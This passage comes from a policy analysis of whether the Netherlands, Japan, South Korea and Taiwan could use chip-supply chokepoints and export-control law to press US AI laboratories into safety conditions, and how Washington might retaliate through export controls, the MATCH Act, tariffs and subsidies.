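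China's effort to build its own EUV machines suggests how long a full replacement could take. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The prototype had made no working chips, and most experts thought China might need another decade to produce a usable machine, according to Mint. The United States would have better suppliers and more cooperation from the companies involved, but it would still be unlikely to finish within the two or three years that matter most for a supply dispute.

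### How a shortage would affect AI progress

A shortage of chips matters only if AI progress depends on them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied this using the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent can complete at a given rate of success. They argue that

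growth in time horizon = c × growth in computing power for research

where both growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant. The reasoning is that larger training runs improve models directly, while experiments on large numbers of chips produce better algorithms. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon eventually halves too.

By this rule, an ASML ban would slow progress only moderately. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the EUV fleet's growth accounts for a factor of 1.25, stopping it would reduce the growth in chip sales to 2-fold a year, which is a quarter slower in logarithmic terms. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months, it would eventually double every five and a half or so. AI companies could avoid this slowdown for a while by outbidding other buyers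 of wafers. A halt in packaging or memory would be far more serious because it would stop most of the growth within months.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with similar algorithms. The results fit the theory reasonably well, but the researchers do not consider them decisive. They also assume that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems could improve AI quickly through better software alone, laboratories might keep advancing with the chips they already had.

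### Whether the allies' leverage is fading

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the most careful case that time is running out. He examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He thinks the chip industry's concentration helps governments, and that they can track new chips more easily than chips already sold. He worries mainly that after chips are sold, they will spread to more places, developers will learn to train one model across many small sites, and better algorithms will reduce the number of chips needed.

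By his figures, control over new chips may not prevent developers from training a dangerous model on chips already in the United States. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and even 100,000 would be only about 0.3% of the American stock, if each chip is roughly equal to an H100. Algorithmic progress also reduces the computing power needed for a given ability, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Whitfill and colleagues' theory suggests that this progress would slow if laboratories had fewer chips for experiments, but a supply ban could not reverse what the laboratories had already learned.

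Withholding chips does much less once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and that nobody can yet prove to another government that every copy has been deleted. If an ally's refusal took two years to cause a shortage, laboratories might train the model it feared in the first year. On this argument, ASML could lose its leverage over safety even if chipmakers still depended on it as much as ever.

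The commercial evidence suggests the opposite. ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to order machines for 2030. Jacob (2026) reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that customers already wait more than a year for delivery. ASML has also negotiated higher prices with its main customers. Although Dylan has doubts about Dutch leverage, he expects the company to become a key bottleneck for AI as demand for computing power grows.

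Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of leverage. Suppliers' power over a laboratory's growth depends on how fast the laboratory wants to grow. At the current growth rate, a year without new chips would leave it 62% short of its planned computing capacity. If capacity were growing by only 20% a year, the same halt would leave it 17% short. Growth in new capacity has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, so this leverage is weaker than at the start of the boom, though still large. It would fall much further if investment in AI collapsed.

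The supply of new chips could also matter during an international pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two rival powers that stop improving their models but keep installing chips. A trailing country that cheated would at first need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but only 5.7 months after two years of accumulating chips. In the main example, deterring such cheating becomes too expensive to sustain after 18.9 months. These results assume, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's recent estimate. Gan does not consider chip suppliers, but suppliers that could slow the accumulation of chips on both sides would give an agreement more time. The allies could slow it much more easily in the United States than in China, which makes some of its own chips.

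Barnett sees no clear point of no return and therefore advises governments to act early. That argument supports conditions better than a ban, because rapid growth in computing capacity makes a ban slow to work but would spread a condition quickly. Suppose TSMC began requiring every accelerator it packaged to include location verification, one of the safeguards Barnett recommends. The 30 million H100-equivalents already in the United States would lack the feature. But if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips with the feature would make up about 85% of the total after two years, and TSMC would not have had to refuse any orders from customers that accepted the terms.

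## What export law allows, and how governments have used it

Taiwan's government would need legal authority to order TSMC to package only accelerators with location verification. Export control laws in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan exist mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from dangerous buyers, and were not written to influence how companies in a friendly country develop civilian software. They still leave some room for a safety condition, mostly because a government that already requires a licence for an item has some freedom to set the licence's terms.

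### Controls on goods, buyers and uses

In March 2025 CSIS compared the allies' powers to control listed goods, named buyers and end uses.

| Government | Can it add goods to its list without worldwide agreement? | Can it restrict named buyers? | Which end uses can it restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security or human rights | Only through EU sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber-surveillance |
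| Japan | Yes, to protect international peace and security | Yes, if linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Possibly, if a group of other countries does the same | Yes, if they are under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, through its own list of entities | Weapons of mass destruction |

CSIS had found no ally that publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI or chip companies, but in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its entity list.

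The Dutch government cannot name buyers, but it can still control individual exports of EUV machines. These machines are on the EU's common control list, so ASML needs a licence to send one to Taiwan. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires the government deciding on a licence to weigh all relevant considerations, including its foreign and security policy and the intended end use. The government can refuse the licence, or later change, suspend or revoke it.

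The Dutch rule that brought immersion machines under control, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), is more explicit. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter breaks them or for reasons of foreign and security policy. Exporters must name the end user, and officials can ask to see the sales contract. The government expected 24 applications at first and then about 20 a year, few enough to examine closely.

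The end user of a lithography machine, however, is the chip factory. According to the official explanation of the Dutch rule, conditions will mainly help ensure that a machine reaches its declared destination and that the buyer uses it correctly there. A safety condition would apply much further down the supply chain, and if TSMC failed to pass it on, the main penalty would be to refuse TSMC its next machine. CSIS notes that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the American Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), so none can claim the same authority over chips that foreign factories make with that ally's machines.

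Taiwan could apply its powers to goods much closer to AI developers in the supply chain. One of its control lists is based on the EU's, which now includes AI chips. In 2025 the EU added chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. An update that took effect on 20 November 2026 added some less powerful data-centre chips, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The controls also cover computers that contain listed chips. If Taiwan adopts the same entries, exporters will need a licence for most accelerators and AI servers, and officials could ask for safety commitments when granting one.

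South Korea has the least freedom to add to its export control list. Until August 2024, its trade ministry could list only goods agreed by the international export control groups. The National Assembly then amended the Foreign Trade Act to recognise equivalent multilateral cooperation, so the ministry could probably list HBM if a smaller group of countries acted together. South Korea might therefore need a coalition for legal reasons as well as for political protection. Another Korean law requires government approval for exports of sensitive chip technology. CSIS reports that Seoul has used it to protect the competitiveness of Korean companies even where there was no link to weapons. But that law covers knowledge of how to make memory, not sales of finished memory chips.

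The Dutch government would find it harder to justify legally withdrawing ASML's engineers than withholding parts. Under the European Union regulation, a government can require a licence for technical assistance only when the work may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. But the Dutch list covers specially designed parts, software and technology for the machines on it, so the government could stop those exports even if the engineers stayed.

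### Whether AI safety is a lawful reason

None of the four countries' export laws mentions the safety of AI models. In the Netherlands, the closest ground for controlling exports is public security. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets member states use this ground to control goods that are not on the EU's common control list. The EU's Court of Justice read it broadly in *Werner* (1995), a case about a German industrial oven bound for Libya. The court held that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance to the country's foreign relations may threaten that security.

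The Dutch government relied on Article 9 for its 2023 rule, and again when it amended the rule through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025). In explaining the 2023 rule, it said that advanced chips can contribute to modern weapons and that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term implications for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. A minister could apply similar reasoning to AI. If a model helped criminals attack Dutch hospitals or make a dangerous virus, it would threaten public security in the Netherlands no matter where its developer had trained it.

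The minister would still have to show that the condition reduced this risk enough to justify the harm to ASML, since Dutch administrative law requires decisions to be reasoned and proportionate. A requirement to admit outside evaluators would be easier to defend than a moratorium. Opponents of the condition could also cite the *Werner* judgment, because a dispute with Washington over ASML could be a serious disturbance to Dutch foreign relations.

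Weapons of mass destruction are a less suitable legal ground. Article 4 of the EU regulation applies when goods "are or may be intended" for use in connection with such weapons. TSMC does not buy machines for that purpose, and AI laboratories try to stop their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The United States stretched this ground in October 2022, when it decided that Americans who supported advanced chip production in China could be supporting weapons of mass destruction. Its allies did not adopt this interpretation. If they did so now, Washington would find it awkward to object in principle, but its interpretation of its own rule would not bind a European court.

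Japan would face a similar problem. Under Article 48 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, it can require licences for exports that it considers an obstacle to international peace and security. It used this power for its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, which did not name China. To use it for a safety condition, Japan would have to argue that careless AI development in the United States endangered international peace. Article 67 lets ministers attach conditions to a licence, but those conditions must be the minimum necessary.

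South Korea and Taiwan have more suitable wording in their general trade laws. Article 5 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade minister restrict exports when necessary to protect human life, health and safety. Article 11 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act allows restrictions for several reasons, including national defence, public order and, most broadly, the needs of government policy. A lawyer could argue that either provision covers outside testing of AI models. South Korea and Taiwan, the two countries whose export restrictions could cause a shortage soonest, therefore have the more promising legal grounds, even though South Korea's power to add to its strategic goods list is weak.

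A government that wanted a firmer legal basis would need a new end-use control for chips used to train or run the most capable models. The legislation would have to specify which models it covered and who could test them, and define the end user as the company that develops the model. It would also have to require each buyer to pass the terms on and give officials a right to the information needed to check compliance. The EU's controls on cyber-surveillance tools are a partial precedent because they depend on how a buyer might treat people, not only on weapons. In 2025, CSIS described this power as untested.

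The Netherlands could not add such a ground alone, because the EU regulation sets the grounds on which members may control exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend it. The European Commission (2026) began evaluating the regulation in June 2026, which gives supporters an opportunity to propose the change. But the previous revision took from September 2016 to May 2021, and the final law was much narrower than the Commission's draft. If the next revision took as long, counting from the start of the evaluation, the EU would adopt it in early 2031.

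### Why The Hague licenses ASML

The EU sets trade policy, but its treaties leave national security to its members. Export controls concern both, so the regulation divides responsibility for them. The Commission maintains the common list of goods that need a licence, and the authorities of the country where the exporter is established decide whether to grant one. ASML is established in the Netherlands, so it applies to the Dutch government for its licences. Wim Casteels, writing in Tech Policy Press, describes export control as a national competence, which is accurate for licensing decisions, though they are made under EU law.

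The Commission cannot refuse ASML a licence or order the Dutch to refuse one. CSIS points out that even when the EU requires a licence for a product, a national government can approve every application. The Commission can add to the common list only goods that the member states have agreed to control through international commitments. Until recently this gave Russia an effective veto through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus. In May 2025 the member states avoided that veto by confirming commitments outside the consensus process, and in April 2026 they accepted more. The resulting additions include four types of equipment associated with EUV lithography.

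The EU has more influence over machines bound for American factories. An EU-wide general authorisation lets exporters send most listed goods to the United States and a few other close partners without individual licences. To impose a condition on an EUV machine for Arizona, the Dutch would probably first need the Commission to remove the United States, or the machines, from that authorisation. The authorisation does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, so the Dutch can attach conditions more easily to machines for factories there, even though the conditions would be aimed at the United States.

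Other EU countries can object to a Dutch export licence but have little power to stop it. A government that thinks an export would harm its essential security can ask the Dutch to refuse the licence, which starts a non-binding consultation of at most ten working days. Its objection is binding only in certain cases, such as when the goods are on its territory and headed for a country like Taiwan.

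The EU has two ways to restrict exports collectively. Sanctions can target a country or a company but need the consent of every member state. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, needs only a qualified majority, but the EU can use it only against a country that is already applying economic pressure to change European policy. The EU could therefore use the instrument if Washington punished the Dutch for imposing a safety condition, but not to impose the condition itself.

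World trade law adds another constraint, because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most restrictions on exports. A government could defend a safety condition as necessary to protect human life or as essential to its security. The security exception covers war and other emergencies in international relations. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States insists that each government judge this for itself, so it would contradict its own position if it challenged an ally's use of the exception.

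Washington would also struggle to enforce a win at the WTO. The organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. Trade law is unlikely to stop a safety condition, though it would affect how an ally wrote one. A rule that covered every developer of powerful models would be easier to defend than one that covered only Americans. It would also suit the Dutch export system, which does not single out countries.

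### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019 to 2023

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need individual licences to sell South Korea three materials used in chips and displays. The controls took effect three days later and covered fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which is used to etch and clean wafers. South Korea was then buying about 94% of its imported polyimide, 92% of its imported photoresist and 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan. On 28 August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners, which meant more paperwork for many other goods.

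Japan said it no longer trusted South Korea's own export controls. Most observers thought it was responding to a South Korean Supreme Court judgment of October 2018, which ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans for forced labour before and during the Second World War. Japan denied the connection. Its law allowed controls for international security, and admitting that it wanted to influence a compensation dispute would have damaged its case at the WTO. Because of this denial, Japan could not openly say what South Korea must do to have the controls lifted.

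South Korea responded by complaining to the WTO on 11 September, removing Japan from its own list of trusted partners a week later and threatening to leave an agreement on sharing military intelligence. It suspended that threat in November, after strong American pressure and hours before the agreement was due to expire.

South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running. Japan began approving some shipments in August, and the companies used their stocks and looked for other suppliers. Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride expanded within months, and the value of South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan remained by far the largest foreign supplier.

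Some of the new supply came from Japanese companies that had moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal because Japan had restricted exports from its own territory and had no equivalent of the FDPR to control what its companies made abroad. A safety condition would give suppliers a similar reason to move. ASML could not easily relocate its network of European suppliers, but makers of photoresist or memory could expand factories in the United States, where an order from their home government would be much harder to enforce.

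Japan kept the controls for three years and eight months, although it eased those on photoresist in December 2019. On 6 March 2023 a new South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims, without requiring Japanese companies to contribute. Japan lifted the controls on the three materials on 23 March, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint the same day. Japan restored South Korea to the trusted list in July.

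Japan got much of what it was thought to want, but there is little evidence that the controls were the reason. President Yoon Suk Yeol came to office in 2022 wanting better relations with Japan, and by then South Korea had become less vulnerable to the controls. Japan could keep them in place partly because they were not a complete ban. Its companies still sold most of what they had sold before, so the policy cost them relatively little, but this also reduced the pressure on South Korea.

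### Taiwan's two-day threat to South Africa

Taiwan's dispute with South Africa began over the status of Taiwan's representative office in Pretoria, the seat of government. South Africa does not recognise Taiwan diplomatically but had long allowed the office to operate there. In October 2024 South Africa told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it reclassified the office as a commercial one. Taiwan suspected pressure from China.

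On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's trade authorities announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products, including chips, to South Africa. They said that South Africa's actions had harmed Taiwan's national and public security. The rule was due to take effect after a 60-day notice period. South Africa pointed out that the semiconductor industry depends on its platinum-group metals, but also offered talks. Taiwan suspended the plan on 25 September.

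South Africa had agreed to talk but had not restored the office's status. The episode shows that Taiwan can prepare controls on chip exports to a particular country by administrative notice, without new legislation, and that even a threat may lead a government to negotiate. Because Taiwan had not blocked any shipments, the episode does not show how quickly South Africa could have found other suppliers.

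Taiwan had little to lose from this threat. South Africa is a small market for its chips, and Taiwan does not depend on it for defence. Taiwan could also drop the plan after two days without much embarrassment, because the notice period was there to allow objections. A similar threat against the United States would affect TSMC's most important customers and the country that supplies most of Taiwan's weapons. Washington might well agree to talks but would probably use the 60 days to prepare a response.

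### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of important decisions at Nexperia, the Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before. For up to a year, Nexperia could not move assets, technology or staff without permission, though it could continue normal production. Karremans said serious management failings at Nexperia threatened the supply of chips to Europe.

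Nexperia's European managers had separately gone to court. On 1 October a chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. The chamber later put almost all of Nexperia's shares under independent management. Its decisions had a different legal basis from the minister's order, which became important when the minister tried to end the dispute.

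China replied on 4 October by prohibiting Nexperia's Chinese factory and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban stopped the company from delivering most of its output. The chips cost very little, but carmakers use them in large numbers and have to test replacements before putting them in a vehicle. Within weeks Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and European manufacturers warned that they would soon have to do the same.

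After President Trump met President Xi on 30 October, China said it would exempt some shipments, and deliveries resumed in early November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called this a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, so Zhang did not get his job back.

The Dutch government had used a law meant to keep goods available, and its action led to a shortage. It had legal authority over Nexperia's head office and European factories but not over the packaging plant in China that the company needed to finish its products. ASML is similarly vulnerable because it depends on an American light source. In both cases, a government can lawfully give orders to a company on its own territory, but another government can stop the company from delivering.

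China's export ban is the closest of these actions to what supporters of a safety condition hope to achieve. China withheld a cheap but essential component that customers could not replace quickly, and the Dutch government changed its decision within seven weeks. But China had a much larger economy than the Netherlands, it lost little revenue from the ban, and its demand was clear. Of these three advantages, the Netherlands could fully control only the clarity of its demand if it used a similar ban against the United States.

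### Using the same powers against the United States

A safety condition would have to be public, so the ally would have to defend its real purpose in court and at the WTO. The choice of legal ground therefore matters more than it did for Japan. When Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, it could cite lax export controls and leave its grievance over compensation unstated.

A dispute over American laboratories would also lack the help that the United States gave in earlier ones. Washington pressed South Korea to keep its intelligence agreement with Japan, and talks between Trump and Xi eased the shortage of Nexperia's chips. Here the United States would be a party to the dispute, and no other country has comparable influence over both sides.

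The allies would also need to hold their position for longer than the Dutch did over Nexperia, which was 50 days, because even a halt in TSMC's packaging would take about three months to leave American laboratories short of chips. Japan kept its controls for far longer but approved most shipments, and no laboratory would run short if its suppliers did the same.

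## What Washington could do in return through technology controls, tariffs and subsidies

If TSMC stopped packaging chips, American AI labs would run short in about three months, sooner than under any other possible cutoff. Washington could start punishing the ally responsible within days. But a useful punishment has to hurt the ally without hurting American AI companies, and some of Washington's most powerful tools would hurt both.

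| American measure | Time before it takes effect | Allies most exposed | Harm to American AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping American parts and software | Days | All four | Severe |
| Refusing licences for allied factories in China | Days to months | South Korea, Taiwan | Small |
| A new FDPR rule on sales to China | About a month | Netherlands, Japan | Small |
| Higher tariffs under proposals already published | Four to five months | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, EU | Small if chips and servers stay exempt |
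| MATCH Act controls | Five to eight months after the bill becomes law | Netherlands, Japan | Small |
| Subsidies for replacement factories | Years | All four | None |

### Orders to American suppliers

Washington controls exports of American parts, so it could stop Cymer's light sources from leaving San Diego for ASML. The foreign direct product rule extends its authority to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in factories whose main equipment derives from American technology. That can cover most of what TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix make, because all three use American machines and most advanced chips are designed with American software. Patents are a weaker tool. An American owner could sue or seek a ban on imports, but the patents from the EUV research of the 1990s have expired. Washington could use its export powers to shut down an allied supplier. TSMC and the Korean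 memory makers, for example, could not keep their factories running for long without American spare parts. But a shutdown would also cut off the supply of American AI chips, leaving American AI companies with the same shortage that the ally had threatened.

The Commerce Department can act quickly because it only has to send a company a letter saying that certain sales now need a licence. In late May 2025 it sent such letters to the leading makers of chip-design software about their sales to China. It withdrew them about five weeks later as part of a trade truce.

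Washington could put narrower pressure on South Korea through its companies' factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and both factories need American tools. The companies used to have standing permission to bring those tools into China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department gave them 120 days' notice that it would end this permission, and it later granted licences covering 2026. TSMC's factory in Nanjing went through the same change. Because the licences are annual, Washington could punish South Korea by refusing to renew them, without disrupting the supply of HBM, which the two companies make in South Korea. The damage would be gradual, because the factories could run for a while on the tools they already had. Refusing licences would also make ordinary memory scarcer for American buyers.

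### What the MATCH Act would add

The Dutch and Japanese already face the prospect of new American controls on their sales to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give American officials 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories of concern. Meanwhile, they would ask the allies that make such equipment to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, they would have to certify that all of these allies had done so, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then have to apply American controls to equipment from the countries named. It could postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply.

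The bill covers every DUV immersion machine, regardless of overlay, so it would erase the distinction between older and newer machines that the Dutch negotiated from 2022 to 2024. It covers foreign machines with any controlled American content, as well as those containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which would include almost any modern machine. ASML therefore could not escape the bill by replacing its American light source. Former American officials had worried that tough controls would lead allies to redesign their machines without American parts, and the clause on chips would make that much harder.

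Supporters say the controls are urgent. Nick Brown told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. He thinks that at that rate China could approach American AI chip production within a decade. He estimates that without new machines China could reach only about a tenth of American production by 2035, even if it used every machine for AI.

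The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the bill, says the Senate text keeps the 150 days plus 90, while the House committee's text allows 240 days from the start. The bill then seemed unlikely to pass until Congress began investigating possible security breaches at Nvidia involving China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the necessary leaders to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

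Eastland also reports that the original bill told officials to refuse permission for ASML's engineers to service restricted machines in China, while the revised version would let officials grant permission in some cases. She calls this a small win for equipment makers, and commercially it is. But it would also give Washington a better means of retaliation than a ban, because Washington could not threaten to stop servicing it had already stopped. Under a licensing system, officials could approve visits while the Dutch cooperated and refuse them soon after The Hague announced a safety condition.

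Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that a full servicing ban would reduce the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to decline within 12 to 18 months. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects that China would probably also retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. He adds that the White House would have discretion over how strictly it enforced the law, so the Dutch could be bargaining over enforcement for years.

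Washington can also apply pressure without using any legal power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders in several meetings that he suspected an EUV machine was in China, before his suspicion became public in June 2026. ASML denied shipping a machine there, or any component specially designed for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, which reported no evidence that a machine had arrived. Days later, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to argue against the MATCH Act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The timing does not prove that Lutnick was trying to weaken their position. But an allegation takes Washington little effort and could justify an investigation or slower licensing.

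### How hard the allies have fought for their sales

At first the Dutch objected mostly alone. In May the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he was worried about the bill's reach outside the United States (Kroet (2026), *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says*). His government said it preferred to judge licences case by case (IO+, *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026)). By November the foreign ministry was calling the bill's reach "unacceptable", and Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands would "not be told what to do". The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Arab News, *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*). His cabinet saw no chance of Congress rejecting the defence budget, and mainly wanted Congress to separate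 the bill from it (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden also backed the Dutch when EU trade ministers met on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of reporting by Politico. Germany has its own interest in ASML because Zeiss and Trumpf supply it. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said European controls were effective and allowed "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, joined by video and pointed out that the bill came from Congress. Sjoerdsma answered that the administration could still choose whether the bill took effect, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

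France promised a European response, but UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US* reports that the French trade minister also said the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill. Poland's deputy economy minister urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

This resistance is broader than in 2023, when other EU members largely left the Dutch to negotiate alone. It shows that European governments will back the Netherlands at some political cost when an American law threatens a major European company. But none of them publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from factories that supply the United States. Jetten said that Americans and Chinese both depend on Europe for this technology, but he said it to argue that a strong ASML was in America's interest, not as a threat.

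A safety condition would take much more resolve than the current dispute over sales to China. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Taiwan and South Korea, where a condition aimed at American AI would mainly apply, bought 63% of ASML's equipment in the third quarter. The Dutch would be risking a market roughly three times as large as the one they are now defending, and ASML would be lobbying against its own government. A government can also care more about safety than sales, so the current dispute does not show how it would act after a serious AI accident. In 2026 European ministers were ready to resist Washington to keep ASML selling, but there is no comparable evidence that they would resist it to make ASML stop.

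### Tariffs and the deals that limit them

Tariffs take longer to impose than export controls, but Washington can apply them to goods unrelated to AI. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration has since rebuilt many of them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. On 24 July it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and many other economies for failing to ban goods made with forced labour, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*. If Washington can use forced labour to justify duties on 60 economies, it could easily describe a foreign condition on chip sales to American companies as a burden on American commerce.

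On 25 November Greer proposed a second set of duties, on 14 economies that he says have built more factories than their own demand justifies. They include the markets of all four chokepoint holders. The public can comment until 5 January, a final decision is due by 11 March, and the duties would generally start within 30 days of that decision (Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*). An ally that announced a safety condition during this period could face a higher rate by April. Trade deals now cap the rates for these partners, but Washington decides whether a partner has kept its side of the deal.

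| Partner | Ceiling on general tariffs | Investment pledged or expected | Terms for a future chip tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 15% | $250 billion by companies, with $250 billion in credit guarantees | No duty within a quota and at most 15% above it |
| South Korea | 15% | $350 billion | No worse than for a partner that trades at least as many chips |
| Japan | 15% | $550 billion | No worse than for other partners |
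| European Union | 15% | $600 billion expected from companies | At most 15% |

The last column concerns a broad tariff on chips under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. Washington had not announced the tariff by 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan's government says Taiwan will also receive any lower rate the United States introduces, and that the chip duty will not be added to other duties (UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*). A narrower 25% tariff under Section 232 already applies to some advanced AI chips, but it exempts those bound for American data centres. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials were due to review the exemption by 1 July and had published nothing by late August.

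The size of Taiwan's quota depends on how much its companies build in the United States. Under terms the Commerce Department published in January 2026, a company building a new American factory can import 2.5 times its planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the factory is finished. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterward. To keep the larger quota, it would have to start building again.

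The deals focus more on investment than on the supply of chips. In their joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with American ones, but it did not promise to keep exporting lithography machines. Malaysia did make such a promise for other scarce inputs in October 2025, when it agreed not to ban or limit exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to the United States. Washington could demand a similar clause on memory or packaging the next time an ally wanted a lower tariff, and a safety condition would then breach the trade agreement.

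South Korea is the clearest case of American pressure on an ally's chip policy. Greer's office objected to the Korean government's support for memory makers, including $530 billion of planned spending over 20 years, and warned that new factories might produce too much. It also complained that this support made the United States more dependent on Korean suppliers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. The office said it might raise the tariff on Korean goods to 25% if it found Seoul's commitments unsatisfactory. The warning about oversupply is premature at best, because customers are asking SK hynix for more than twice the HBM it can make. The complaint about dependence is more revealing, because Washington objected to a chokepoint even though Seoul has never used it against the United States.

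Seoul has not given way: a trade official rejected many of the American arguments and said the government planned no abrupt change of policy, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. The government still intends to support four new chip factories. But it was defending investments that its companies want, and it expects the 15% tariff cap to hold. The AI boom has also made South Korea a more obvious target. Its trade surplus with the United States reached $102.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the figure for all of 2025, largely because of chips.

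### Grants, shares and factories

Subsidies work too slowly to punish an ally during a dispute, but they reduce what Washington would lose in a later one. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department awarded up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, $4.7 billion to Samsung and $458 million to SK hynix for factories in the United States. The department pays in stages as companies meet their targets, so it can withhold money from unfinished projects. Washington has also used the grants to change how companies behave, though so far mainly towards China. Recipients must limit their expansion there for ten years or risk having to repay the grant.

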